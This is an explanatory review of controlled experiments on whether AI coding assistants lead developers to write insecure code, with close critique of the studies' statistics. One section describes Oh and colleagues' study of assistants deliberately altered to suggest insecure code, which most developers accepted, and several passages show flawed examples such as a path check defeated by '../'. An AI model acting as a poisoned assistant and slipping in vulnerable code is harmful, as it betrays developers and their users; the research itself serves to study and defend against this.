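Testing a model without a developer can also make it look better than it would in practice. Researchers write clear requests, while a real user may leave out an important detail or ask the agent to get rid of an inconvenient security error. A developer may also make a safe suggestion unsafe while adapting it.

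The effect of a flawed suggestion probably depends a great deal on who receives it. NYU Tandon's *Award-winning Tandon researchers are exposing the flaws underwriting AI-generated code* reports that the researchers who tested Copilot in 2021 suggested experienced programmers would easily catch such errors in review, but beginners might not. This is their opinion, as they didn't test any programmers. Observations of professionals who missed serious flaws in their agents' code suggest that it is too optimistic about experienced programmers.

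Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, one of the team, also expected a "multiplication effect" when a programmer who pays little attention to security uses an assistant. The team's second experiment found a way this could happen: Copilot's suggestions were nearly always as safe or unsafe as the database function already in the file. A developer who accepts a query built by joining strings therefore gives the assistant an unsafe example to copy the next time they need a query.

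## The Stanford experiment on security and confidence

*Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (2026) points out that only a comparison of people working with and without an assistant can show whether the assistant leads them to ship less secure code. Perry and colleagues ran such a comparison at Stanford University and first released the results in 2022. On four of the five tasks they analysed, a smaller share of people with an assistant than without one gave secure answers. On all five, the people with an assistant were more confident on average that their answers were secure. The statistical evidence for the difference in security is borderline, although people often quote the difference as an established fact.

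### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 54 people, mostly students at two large American universities, and excluded those who quit or failed a simple question about reading a loop. The 47 who remained were 66% undergraduates, 19% graduate students and 15% professionals. Thirty-three had an AI assistant, and the other 14 were the control group. Both groups could search the web and install any software library.

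The assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model for writing code. Participants typed requests into a panel beside their editor, then copied across whatever they wanted to use. They had two hours for six short tasks. The researchers discarded one task, which involved displaying a visitor's text in a browser, because the instructions were too vague and many participants just used a pop-up message. The other five were:

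- encrypt and decrypt text with a secret key, in Python;
- sign a message with a secret key, in Python;
- open a file, but only if it is inside a folder called `/safedir`, in Python;
- add a student's name and age to a database, in JavaScript;
- turn a number such as 7000000 into the text "7,000,000", in C.

Only the file task mentioned a security requirement.

Two raters judged whether each answer worked and whether it was secure. Their agreement on security ranged from 0.68 to 0.88 across tasks, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they disagreed, three of the researchers discussed the answer and the majority decided.

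The control group was so small that each person in it accounts for seven percentage points. The groups also differed slightly in experience. According to the paper's lists of participants, the median programming experience was six years in the control group and four in the assisted group, which may have given the control group an advantage, but six of the seven professionals were in the assisted group. About three in ten people in each group had taken a security class.

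### Secure answers by task

The table shows how many answers were fully secure in Perry and colleagues' published results. The paper reports percentages, and the counts are calculated from those and the group sizes.

| Task | With assistant (33 people) | Without assistant (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 7 (21%) | 6 (43%) |
| Signing | 1 (3%) | 3 (21%) |
| File access | 4 (12%) | 4 (29%) |
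| SQL database | 12 (36%) | 7 (50%) |
| Number formatting in C | 7 (21%) | 2 (14%) |

Across the five tasks, only 31 of the assisted group's 165 answers (19%) and 22 of the control group's 70 (31%) were fully secure.

The gap was clearest in encryption. Seventeen of the 33 assisted answers were insecure, compared with 2 of the 14 in the control group. The rest were secure, partly secure or impossible to judge. Assisted participants were more likely to use trivial ciphers, such as ones that replace each letter with another.

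Perry and colleagues' lecture slides show an encryption function that the assistant wrote. It combines each character of the message with a character of the key, using a simple operation called XOR. Applying the same operation again restores the message, so anyone who tests the code by encrypting and decrypting some text will find that it works. But an attacker who can guess part of a message can work out the matching part of the key.

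An answer could use a strong cipher and still be flawed. One participant, who had 48 years of programming experience and had taken a security class, received code that used the AES cipher. The code was set up to produce an authentication tag, which lets the recipient detect tampering, but the function never returned the tag. The participant assumed the tag wasn't needed and submitted the code.

In the signing task, a secure answer had to avoid a weak source of random numbers, because an attacker who can predict those numbers may be able to recover the secret key. The assistant often chose libraries described as insecure in their own documentation. But weak randomness was the main problem in both groups and affected almost the same proportion of answers, 20 of 33 with the assistant and 9 of 14 in the control group.

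The groups differed more in how many signing answers were blank, didn't run or couldn't be assessed, with 12 in the assisted group and 2 in the control group. The assisted group's low share of secure answers is therefore partly due to people failing to produce usable code.

One participant with 44 years of programming experience received signing code that failed because it didn't import a library it needed. The participant added the import, wrote some tests and submitted the code when it passed them. The tests checked whether signing worked, so the code passed despite its weak randomness.

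According to the slides, participants in the control group visited the libraries' documentation, while those with an assistant relied on it instead. This could explain part of the difference in security. In the earlier Android experiment by Acar and colleagues, developers who used the official documentation also wrote a larger share of their working solutions securely.

In the database task, the assistant often built queries by joining strings, which left them open to SQL injection. One participant's first request didn't mention SQL and produced nothing useful. The participant then asked for a function to add the inputs to an SQL table, received an unsafe query and copied it into the editor.

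The C task gave no clear result. The assisted group had a slightly higher share of fully secure answers but made significantly more mistakes involving integer overflow, where a number is too large for its allotted space. The slides show code that turns a negative number positive by multiplying it by −1. This fails for −2,147,483,648, the lowest value a standard 32-bit integer can hold, because the highest is 2,147,483,647. The assistant was also bad at C and often replied in JavaScript or Go. Nobody copied its output directly for this task.

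Two of the researchers watched the screen recordings to trace where mistakes came from. They attributed SQL injection flaws to the assistant for 30% of the assisted participants and to other sources for 6%. This is evidence of how the flaws got into the code, but some of these participants might have made the same mistake without an assistant.

### A path check that looked right

In the file task, one participant asked for a security feature, received it and still ended up with a vulnerability. The participant, a graduate student with 12 years of programming experience, first asked the assistant for a function that takes a path (a file's location written as text) and opens the file. The assistant supplied one that worked. The student then asked it not to open files outside `/safedir`, and the assistant added a check on how the path began. In Python, a function of this kind could look like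 this:

```
def open_file(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

The student accepted the assistant's version. If someone tests such a function, it opens `/safedir/notes.txt` and returns nothing for `/etc/passwd`, a system file outside the folder, as the student wanted.

However, two dots in a path mean "go up one folder". The path `/safedir/../etc/passwd` passes the check because it starts with `/safedir`, but it leads to `/etc/passwd`. An attacker who controls the path can therefore read any file the program has permission to open. A separate folder called `/safedir-private` would also pass the check, because its name starts with the same characters.

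Symbolic links cause a similar problem. A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to another location. If `/safedir` contains a link named `b` to a folder elsewhere, the path `/safedir/b/a.txt` passes the check but opens a file outside `/safedir`. The researchers tested participants' code with a path like this.

A safer function works out the file's real location, following any links and double dots, before checking whether it is inside `/safedir`. Participants who gave secure answers tended to know about this step already or to find it while searching the web. Perry and colleagues suggest that people with an assistant may have been less likely to search.

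### Confidence in the answers

The researchers asked participants how strongly they agreed with statements such as "I think I solved this task securely." The assisted group's average rating was higher than the control group's on every task. The study was the first controlled experiment to find that people with an AI assistant were more confident in their code's security, even though they often wrote less secure code.

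The difference also appeared among people whose answers were insecure. On the encryption task, assisted participants with insecure answers gave their own solutions an average security rating of 3.5, compared with 2.0 in the control group. But the control group had only two insecure answers to that task in the published results, so the 2.0 average comes from at most two people.

Within the assisted group, participants who gave insecure answers reported more trust in the assistant's ability to write secure code. Their average trust rating was 4.0 on the file task, compared with 1.5 for those who gave secure answers. On the signing task, the averages were 3.53 and 1.0. These gaps are large, but only four assisted participants gave a fully secure answer on the file task, and only one did on the signing task, so the 1.0 is a single person's rating.

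Participants trusted the assistant for different reasons. One was reassured to see library functions in its code. Another was weak at JavaScript and assumed it knew more. A third was unsure whether an encryption key had to be a prime number but decided, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now."

Trust may have led some people to skip checks. But participants rated their trust after the task, so noticing a flaw in the assistant's code could have led them to fix it and then report less trust. Security knowledge could also explain both the trust ratings and the security of the code, since people who know about symbolic links are more likely to write a safe file function and to distrust an unsafe one.

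The difference in confidence between the two groups is better evidence of cause because the researchers decided who had an assistant. However, they presented it as a comparison of averages, without a significance test. The comparison also measures confidence in the code, not how well people could tell good answers from bad. An assistant could raise everyone's confidence equally, including that of people who were right to feel confident.

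### How much participants copied and edited

The researchers measured acceptance as the share of the assistant's outputs that participants copied into their editor.

| Task | Copied by people without security experience | Copied by people with security experience |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 22.4% | 9.2% |
| Signing | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| File access | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| SQL database | 25.3% | 6.7% |
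| Number formatting in C | 0% | 0% |

These rates look low partly because participants made an average of 4.6 requests per task. Someone who made that many requests and copied one output would have a rate of 22%, even if their whole answer came from that output.

Participants without security experience copied more than twice as large a share of the AI's outputs for encryption as those with experience, and nearly four times as large a share for SQL. This is consistent with knowledge making people more selective, but the two groups barely differed on the other tasks. Only ten participants with access to the AI had taken a security class, so one or two unusual people could have changed these figures considerably.

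The researchers also compared each answer with the most similar output the participant had received, and measured how much text would have to change to turn one into the other. By this measure, 87% of the secure answers had needed substantial edits. The amount of editing varied more among the insecure and partly secure answers.

Perry and colleagues plausibly suggest that secure answers may require more informed changes from the user, but the figure doesn't show that editing made the answers secure. A participant who understands SQL injection is more likely to rewrite an unsafe query, but also more likely to have written a safe one without any suggestion. Large edits also don't necessarily improve security, since renaming every variable in the path check would change much of its text without fixing the vulnerability.

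The measure also treats an answer that a participant wrote without the assistant as a heavily edited suggestion. Using the assistant was optional, and a participant who ignored its output and adapted a secure example from a website would have an answer very different from its suggestions. The assisted group's 31 secure answers include seven for the C task, where nobody directly copied the assistant's output.

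To measure the effect of editing, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants to rework the assistant's code and others to submit it unchanged.

The finding about *temperature*, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, has a similar problem. About half of the assisted participants never changed it. On the encryption task, 20% of answers were insecure among those who did, compared with 70% among those who didn't. On the file task, the figures were 50% and 81%. Changing the temperature might have given participants better alternatives to choose from, but people who experiment with settings may simply be more careful or capable programmers.

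### How strong the evidence is

Perry and colleagues state in their abstract that participants with the assistant "wrote significantly less secure code", but they omit the word "significantly" from the abstract of their 2023 workshop version. The title of a Schneier on Security blog post, *Code Written with AI Assistants Is Less Secure*, presents the result of this one experiment as a general fact.

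Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when its *p-value* is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if the assistant in fact had no effect. Perry and colleagues used a chi-squared test, a standard way to compare proportions, and several of their comparisons met this threshold:

- insecure answers to the encryption task (p = 0.017);
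- secure answers to the signing task (p = 0.039);
- mistakes with symbolic links in the file task (p = 0.019);
- SQL injection flaws in the database task (p = 0.041).

One of these comparisons is about secure answers, another is about insecure answers, and two are about particular mistakes. The more outcomes researchers compare, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. The overall difference in secure answers to the file task, 4 of 33 against 4 of 14, was not significant.

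The signing result also depends on only four secure answers in the whole experiment, too few for a chi-squared test to be reliable. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.07 for signing and about 0.02 for encryption, so the evidence for the encryption result is stronger.

The SQL result has a more serious problem, because the published paper gives two different figures for the control group. In the text, 7% of the group (1 of 14) wrote code that was open to SQL injection, but in the results table the figure is 21% (3 of 14).

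The table is probably right. According to the text, 64% of the control group wrote code that worked. That matches the table, in which 43% wrote working, secure code and 21% wrote working code with the flaw. If only 7% had the flaw, no more than 50% could have written working code. The 7% figure fits the results in an earlier version of the paper, so the researchers may have corrected the table but missed one sentence in the text.

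With this correction, the difference is no longer close to significant. The published p-value of 0.041 matches a chi-squared test of 12 of 33 people against 1 of 14. With 3 of 14, the p-value is about 0.32. Lecture slides and articles based on the earlier version may also give the old figures for secure SQL answers, which were 39% with the assistant and 64% without it.

Perry and colleagues also ran a separate logistic regression for each task, adjusting for whether participants were students, how long they had been programming and whether they had taken a security class. The assistant again had its strongest effect in the encryption task (p = 0.018).

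But running five tests raises the chance of a false positive. If the assistant had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 23% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets stricter thresholds when there are several tests. The encryption result missed its threshold of 0.01, and none of the other results came near theirs.

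They then combined all five tasks in a single regression. The estimated effect was a 47% reduction in the odds of a secure answer (p = 0.056), with a 95% confidence interval from a 72% reduction to a 2% increase. Not having taken a security class had an effect of almost the same size (p = 0.049).

P-values of 0.049 and 0.056 differ little in practice, and the combined result is not evidence that the assistant was harmless. The assistant most likely made participants' code less secure, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance with much confidence.

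The uncertainty may be somewhat greater than the interval shows, because each person contributed up to five answers and the regression's listed variables don't include the individual participant. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so five of them provide less information than answers from five different people. The result also depends on the researchers' decision to count partly secure answers as secure for the encryption and file tasks but as insecure for signing.

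### What has aged

Codex-davinci-002 is several generations old. Current models are much better at writing working code and would rarely write JavaScript when asked for C. The best ones also write secure code more often. The percentages from this experiment are therefore a poor estimate of how current assistants affect security.

People also use assistants differently now. Participants in the experiment had to copy code from one panel into another, which at least gave them a reason to look at it. Inline completions and agents don't require that step, which could make unreviewed code more common. But an agent can run tests, read a library's documentation and correct its own mistakes, which codex-davinci-002 could not do in the experiment.

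Participants wrote short functions with no surrounding project, and their code went straight to the raters. In a real project, existing code also influences what the assistant suggests, and scanners or colleagues may catch flaws before release.

The researchers acknowledge that their participants, mostly students, may not represent the people most likely to use assistants regularly. Professional developers may know more about security and have more reason to test their code. The study included only seven professionals, just one of them in the control group, which is too few to show whether professionals would do better.

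## Other experiments with developers and why results differ

Several other experiments compare people coding with and without an AI assistant, and most do not confirm Perry and colleagues' result. In four experiments with ordinary assistants, researchers found no statistically significant overall increase in security flaws. In a fifth, researchers tampered with the assistant so that it suggested insecure code, and most of the professional developers who asked it for code used what it gave them.

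The first four results make it less likely that assistants greatly harm security, but most samples were small. Participants also wrote a lot of insecure code with or without an assistant.

### A shopping list in C

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, asked computer science students to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program, such as adding an item or saving the list to a file. The researchers chose C because its programmers manage memory themselves and easily make dangerous mistakes. Half of the 58 students who finished had a Copilot-like assistant, which ran on OpenAI's code-cushman-001 model and showed grey completions at the cursor. The students had two weeks and could use the internet.

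Three of the researchers then read all the code together, without knowing which group each program came from. They counted a flaw as severe if its type was on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses.

The researchers concluded that assisted students produced severe flaws at a rate no more than 10% higher than the control group's. The 10% is the largest increase they were willing to tolerate, a figure they borrowed from medical trials. They did not measure an increase, although other papers sometimes present the result as an increase of up to 10%. In functions that passed the basic tests, the assisted group averaged 22% fewer severe flaws per line of code.

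They used a *non-inferiority test*, which starts from the assumption that the assistant makes code worse by more than a tolerated amount and checks whether the data contradict it. If the control group had 10 severe flaws per 1,000 lines, for example, the data would have to rule out a rate above 11 with the assistant. The p-value was 0.04 for functions that compiled and 0.06 for those that also passed the basic tests. The second result narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and it concerns the code most likely to reach users, because that code appears to work.

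Counting flaws per line can favour an assistant that writes longer code, and the assisted students wrote 281 lines on average, compared with 248 for the control group. Counting per function avoids this problem. The rows of the paper's results table list 262 severe flaws in the assisted group's 124 working functions and 196 in the control group's 92, or about 2.1 per function in both groups. The table's printed totals don't quite match its rows, but they also give similar rates for the two groups.

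The assisted group therefore finished about a third more working functions, with about a third more severe flaws in total. The control group would presumably have added similar flaws if it had finished as many functions. So an assistant can increase the number of flaws in a product without making any function less secure, because developers finish more code.

The researchers also traced the source of the flaws in the assisted group's code. Students had typed 60% of the code themselves, and that portion contained 63% of the flaws. The rest of the code came from suggestions, some of which the students had edited. The suggestions had about as many flaws per line as the students' own code.

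Many students stored the address of an item's name instead of copying the name, so the program could keep using that memory after releasing it. The paper lists 24 AI-assisted students whose finished code had this flaw. Together they received 230 suggestions containing it and accepted 53, or 23%.

The 23% figure is a rare direct measurement of how often people accept flawed suggestions, and it is close to the overall acceptance rates for most completion tools. Without the acceptance rate for sound suggestions, it is unclear whether the students were being selective. The figure also leaves out students who avoided the flaw, and one person received 69 of the 230 suggestions.

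For 17 of the 24 students, the flaw first appeared in a suggestion. The other seven wrote it themselves, and in five of those cases the assistant later suggested it too. This fits Pearce and colleagues' earlier finding that Copilot tends to match the security of the code already in the file.

The experiment has two main weaknesses. The researchers randomly assigned 105 students to the two groups, but only 58 handed in code, and the students who dropped out may have differed between the groups. Most of the flaws also involved memory, which rarely causes trouble in languages such as Python and JavaScript.

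### An easier problem and a harder one

In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) had 25 people, all but two of them students, solve two problems in C. One required a sign-in function, and the other required a program that read transactions from a file, carried them out and renamed the file. Each person had an hour per problem and used Copilot for only one of them. The researchers told everyone to write secure code, then checked every working solution by hand for 11 types of flaw in the sign-in code and 12 in the transaction code.

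The paper reports scores out of 100. Converted back into flaws, the averages are:

| Problem | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in (easier) | 2.5 flaws (10 people) | 2.1 flaws (10 people) |
| Transactions (harder) | 5.2 flaws (10 people) | 6.0 flaws (8 people) |

The data are too thin to show whether Copilot improved or harmed security. On the harder problem, the difference favored Copilot but was less than one flaw per person and far from significant (p = 0.36). On the easier problem, the average was slightly worse with Copilot (p = 0.44). The abstract nevertheless associates Copilot with more secure solutions to harder problems, and later papers repeat this.

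Asare and colleagues suggest an explanation for the apparent benefit: people struggling with a hard problem may settle for anything that works, while the security of Copilot's suggestions stays the same. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that they did not test it.

The participants accepted 84% of Copilot's suggestions, several times the usual rate in workplaces, and later edited about a fifth of those they accepted. The researchers checked beforehand that Copilot could solve the problems using the documented helper functions in the file. A self-contained exercise with clear instructions may suit an assistant much better than a typical day's work.

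### An assistant that gives insecure answers

It is hard to tell from these results how well developers catch bad suggestions, because assisted code with few flaws may have come from careful developers or from good suggestions. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) removed this uncertainty in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* by using tools they had altered to suggest insecure code.

Another experiment split 30 professional developers, 12 of them security experts, into three groups. One group had a tool like ChatGPT that wrote code from a description, another had a code completion tool, and the third had no tool. Everyone did three tasks, which involved encrypting data, querying a database and looking up an internet address.

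Developers with the ChatGPT-like tool accepted its insecure code 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the task. Between 70% and 100% of their solutions were vulnerable, compared with 30% to 80% in the completion group. The ChatGPT-like tool also led to more insecure code than having no tool.

This is the cleanest test here of whether developers notice bad suggestions, and they usually didn't. The result is similar to that of Anthropic's test with planted commands, in which 86% of testers approved a dangerous action. But the study had only 30 developers in three groups, so one person's choice could change a group's percentage by about ten points.

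An ordinary assistant gives good answers much more often than the one in the experiment, so the experiment doesn't show how much insecure code an ordinary assistant adds. A completion tool may fill in only the settings of an encryption function and leave the developer to write the rest, which gives it fewer opportunities to introduce a flaw. The lower rate in the completion group therefore doesn't prove that those developers reviewed more carefully.

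Oh and colleagues separately surveyed 238 people, mostly students, who often trusted suggested code, particularly from completion tools. Respondents tended to overlook that someone might have tampered with the tool.

### Freelancers with and without Gemini

Jost and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with freelance developers recruited through the website Upwork. The final sample had 159 people in three groups of 53. One group used the free version of Google's Gemini, one used the paid version, and one used no AI.

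Participants built part of a Python web application in which users register, log in and manage a list of links. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security. They scored each working solution out of five, with one point for storing passwords safely and one for avoiding each of four other flaws.

| | No AI (47 solutions) | Free Gemini (41) | Paid Gemini (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average security score | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
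| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor input checking | 83% | 90% | 78% |

In *cross-site request forgery*, another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended, such as one to delete their links. Almost nobody in any group prevented it.

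Both Gemini groups scored higher on average than the group without AI, but the overall difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.077). The paid Gemini group scored significantly higher than the group without AI before correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.025), but not after (p = 0.065). This result is about as borderline as the Stanford one, but in the opposite direction.

The clearest improvement was in password storage. About 19% of the solutions written with Gemini stored passwords insecurely, compared with 40% of those written without it. A chi-squared test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.006, or about 0.03 after multiplying by five to allow for the five flaws compared.

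One participant reported that Gemini's first answers stored passwords as plain text, and others complained of outdated code. But widely used libraries include a standard solution for safe password storage, so an assistant can supply it in a few lines. The task did not obviously call for the protection usually needed to prevent request forgery, and only four participants mentioned taking any steps against it.

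Participants with Gemini estimated after the task that they had adopted about 57% of its suggestions. Because this is their own estimate, it isn't comparable with acceptance rates from logs.

The scores leave out 21 people whose programs didn't work. Of the programs written with free Gemini, 77% worked, compared with 89% of those written without AI and 94% of those written with the paid version. The scored groups may therefore have differed in skill, even if the original groups did not. People also worked remotely, and the researchers couldn't check which tools they used. The researchers excluded 30 people whose survey answers showed that they had not followed the rules. If others in the control group secretly used AI, the experiment would understate any effect, good or bad.

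### Whether experience made a difference

Jost and colleagues found that more experienced programmers wrote more secure code, but their paper gives two different figures for the size of the effect. According to the text, a one-standard-deviation increase in programming experience (nearly five years) multiplied the odds of passing a security check by 1.43. The results table gives 1.23, and a few lines later the text also reports a 23% increase.

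Both figures are statistically significant, so the conclusion stands, but the relationship is weak. The correlation between experience and security score was 0.2, which means experience accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores.

Security experience didn't help. Participants who reported having it averaged 1.95 points, compared with 2.20 for those who reported none, though the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that overconfidence could be the cause. A simpler possibility is that the category was too broad, since it grouped people who had taken a single course with people who had worked for security companies. In the Stanford experiment, by contrast, participants who had taken a security class wrote more secure code.

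### Professionals using security libraries

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Copilot helps developers use ready-made security code correctly. The researchers recruited 44 professionals through the website Freelancer, gave each of them two Java tasks and let them use Copilot for one. Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much newer model than those in the early experiments. The researchers told participants that their code would be judged on whether it worked and whether it was secure.

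The first task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. All 44 solutions worked, and Copilot cut the average time from 26 minutes to 14. The second was to count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox using OAuth, a system that lets an application access someone's account without learning their password. Without Copilot, 10 of 22 people (45%) succeeded, taking 62 minutes on average. With Copilot, 20 of 22 (91%) succeeded, averaging 23 minutes.

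None of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, 19 of 22 people without Copilot and 18 of 22 with it wrote code that could use an outdated, insecure version of the encryption protocol. Nobody in either group checked that the server's certificate (the digital document that proves its identity) belonged to the server they meant to reach. An attacker with a valid certificate for a different server could therefore intercept the connection.

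In the OAuth task, nobody added any of three protections the researchers looked for, one of which stops an attacker from using a stolen authorisation code. Two people without Copilot also sent data over an unencrypted connection, but nobody with Copilot did.

For OAuth, Copilot doubled the number of working programs, but all of them were insecure. Similarly, in the Android experiment by Acar and colleagues, Stack Overflow helped developers finish more programs but not more secure ones.

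### Few questions about security

Participants knew that the researchers would assess security, but only seven mentioned it in their requests to Copilot. Five of those seven had copied the wording of the task, so only two deliberately asked for help with security.

One participant finished a working OAuth program and asked Copilot to review it. Copilot recommended secure storage for credentials, among other things, but the participant ended the task without changing anything. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert. Its first answer still contained all three flaws that the researchers had found in the connection task, including code that accepted any certificate. When the participant asked it to check the security again, it corrected that flaw.

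After each task, participants rated how much they agreed that they had solved it securely. They disagreed in only 11 of 88 responses, though every solution was flawed. Of those 11 responses, 3 came from people who had used Copilot and 8 from people who had not. This difference is in the same direction as the Stanford finding that assistants raise confidence, but the researchers found no significant effect of Copilot on these ratings.

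Confidence also differed little between the groups in the Gemini experiment. The freelancers rated their code's security at 5.2 out of 7 without AI, 5.4 with the free version and 5.5 with the paid one. Two later experiments, one much larger than Stanford's, have therefore found no clear rise in confidence with AI. In both, however, people were confident in insecure code whether or not they had AI help.

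### Asking the assistant for a security review

Mousavi and colleagues then tested what would have happened if more people had asked Copilot to make the code more secure. They added one more request to 38 participants' saved Copilot conversations: "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices."

In the connection task, this corrected 13 of the 14 cases in which the code allowed an outdated protocol, as well as the one case in which it accepted any certificate. It added the missing check on the server's name in 42% of cases. In 45% of the remaining cases, Copilot recommended the check but didn't add it.

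The request did little to improve the OAuth programs. Copilot advised against leaving secrets in the code and suggested ways to restrict access to stored tokens, but the researchers considered these inadequate. Copilot did not mention the three protections missing from every program.

The protocol result is encouraging because a one-sentence request was enough to fix nearly every flaw. It also means that the model's first answer was not the best it could produce. But a developer who gets this kind of help on an easy problem might wrongly conclude that the assistant has found everything. The same request missed most of the OAuth flaws, and nothing in the reply showed that it was less complete.

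A review afterwards may also work better than a warning beforehand. Zhao and colleagues found that telling a coding agent in advance which weakness to avoid helped only slightly. But the tasks and models were too different for a proper comparison. Developers would also still have to apply the corrections and test the result, and they may not, like the participant who asked for a review and ignored it.

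### Finding no difference

People often shorten "the researchers found no significant difference" to "there is no difference", which is a much stronger claim. Researchers can fail to find a significant difference just because their experiment was too small.

Suppose an assistant really lowered the share of secure answers from 31% to 19%, as in the combined figures from the Stanford experiment. With one answer per person, researchers would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Giving each person several tasks reduces that number, but an experiment with 10 people in one group and 8 in the other would usually miss even a large effect.

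In the Gemini experiment, the confidence interval for the free version's effect ran from a 12% reduction to a 93% increase in the odds of passing a security check. Because this range includes zero effect, the researchers could not show that the free version helped. They also could not rule out a large benefit, but a large harm is unlikely.

The corresponding interval in the Stanford experiment ran from a 72% reduction in the odds of a secure answer to a 2% increase. The two intervals barely overlap. The experiments used different definitions of security, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that chance alone may not explain the disagreement.

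A test can also be so hard that it hides real differences, which is called a *floor effect*. If two groups of children take a university physics exam and everyone scores zero, we can't tell from the scores which group knows more. In the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, the share of fully secure solutions has this problem because it was zero with and without Copilot. Counting individual flaws helps a little, but nobody in either group checked the server's name, so that flaw can't reveal a difference either.

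The Gemini experiment has a milder version of the problem. At least 93% of solutions in every group were open to request forgery, so that point in the five-point score hardly distinguished between groups. Far fewer had flaws in password storage or were open to SQL injection, so those two points could show a difference, and solutions written with Gemini did better on both.

### Why the results differ

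The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Assistant | How it gave code | Task | Security with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Codex (davinci-002) | Answers in a side panel | Short tasks, including encryption | Probably worse |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Codex (cushman-001) | Completions | Shopping list in C | About the same |
| Asare and colleagues | Copilot | Completions | Sign-in and transactions in C | Too few people to tell |
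| Oh and colleagues | Tools altered to be insecure | Written answers or completions | Encryption, database and address lookup | Worse with written answers |
| Jost and colleagues | Gemini | Chat | Python web application | Possibly better |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Copilot (GPT-4o) | Completions and chat | Java security libraries | Poor with or without it |

Newer models are an obvious explanation for the better results in 2026. In the 2021 tests of Copilot, 66% of programs that involved protecting credentials were vulnerable. Fewer than one in five of the working programs that freelancers wrote with Gemini stored passwords insecurely. The difference is large, though some of it may come from the freelancers correcting Gemini's mistakes.

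But the age of the model can't explain why the early experiments disagreed. The Stanford team and Sandoval and colleagues both used OpenAI's Codex models from the same period. If anything, the students in Sandoval's study had the less powerful model, which the researchers chose for its speed.

The task probably explains more, because an assistant's effect on security depends on what the developer would have done without it. In the Stanford encryption task, people in the control group looked up established libraries, while the assistant sometimes offered its users a simple cipher instead, which was easy to break. In the shopping-list task, there was no library to find, and the students and the model made similar memory mistakes. For passwords, Gemini may have replaced a developer's poor solution with the standard one.

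If this is right, assistants could improve security in some parts of a program and damage it in others, and a single overall score would partly hide both effects. No experiment's result would then hold for all programming.

The amount of code in each suggestion may also matter. The Stanford participants asked for whole functions and copied them across. The shopping-list assistant could add at most 64 tokens (roughly 250 characters) at a time, so students had to keep making decisions. Oh and colleagues also found more insecure code with the tool that wrote complete answers. Neither comparison is conclusive, and the freelancers with Gemini could also ask for whole functions, with no visible harm to security.

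Whether participants were students or professionals seems to matter less. Students in the shopping-list study wrote code that was about as secure with the assistant as without it. The professionals with the altered tool, more than a third of whom were security experts, accepted most of its insecure suggestions.

Instructions about security could also have influenced the results. Asare, Jost, Mousavi and their colleagues all told participants to write secure code or said that they would assess security, and none of them found significant harm. Developers at work seldom get such a reminder before each task. The reminder may have made participants check suggestions more carefully, so these experiments could understate the risk in ordinary work.

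However, the reminder evidently had limits, since only two of the 44 professionals using Java deliberately asked Copilot about security. To measure the reminder's effect, researchers would have to give it to only some participants, and provide an assistant to only some people in each group.

Results may differ again with coding agents. The participants in these experiments used completion or chat tools, so they decided which pieces of code to use and how to fit them together, but an agent can make many of those decisions itself. Bappy and colleagues observed developers using an agent, and most of them missed security problems, but the study had no comparison group working without one. Becker and colleagues' trial of experienced developers randomly assigned some tasks to be done without AI, but it was designed mainly to measure speed.

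## Insecure AI-written code in public projects and live applications

Many AI-written files in public projects contain security weaknesses, and researchers have traced dozens of published vulnerabilities to AI coding tools. Developers accepted and kept most of this code, unlike code generated in laboratory tests. But studies of published code rarely show whether anyone reviewed it first, and many do not compare it with human-written code. They also cover only code that researchers can recognise as AI-written.

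### How researchers recognise AI-written code

If a developer accepts a completion by pressing Tab, the saved file looks the same as if they had typed the code. Researchers therefore identify AI-written code by traces that developers or their tools happen to leave, and each kind of trace gives a different sample.

Some studies search public code for comments such as "written with ChatGPT". Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, suspect that this method over-represents students, less experienced developers and projects with careful documentation. It also misses private company code and code from anyone who used an assistant without mentioning it.

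A comment may show where AI-written code starts, but seldom where it ends. Schreiber and Tippe counted everything below the comment as AI-written. The first security finding was typically 43 lines below the comment, where the code may have been the developer's own.

Some projects state in their description that an AI wrote all the code. In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023) accepted such statements as evidence of AI authorship for 116 projects, which supplied more than half of the files they studied. People who announce that Copilot wrote their whole project are probably trying it out, so their code may be rougher than most.

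Some coding agents add their name to each commit, which makes their work easy to find. Inline completions leave no such label, and developers can remove the ones agents add. A sample based on these labels therefore contains mostly agents' work, from developers who left the label in place.

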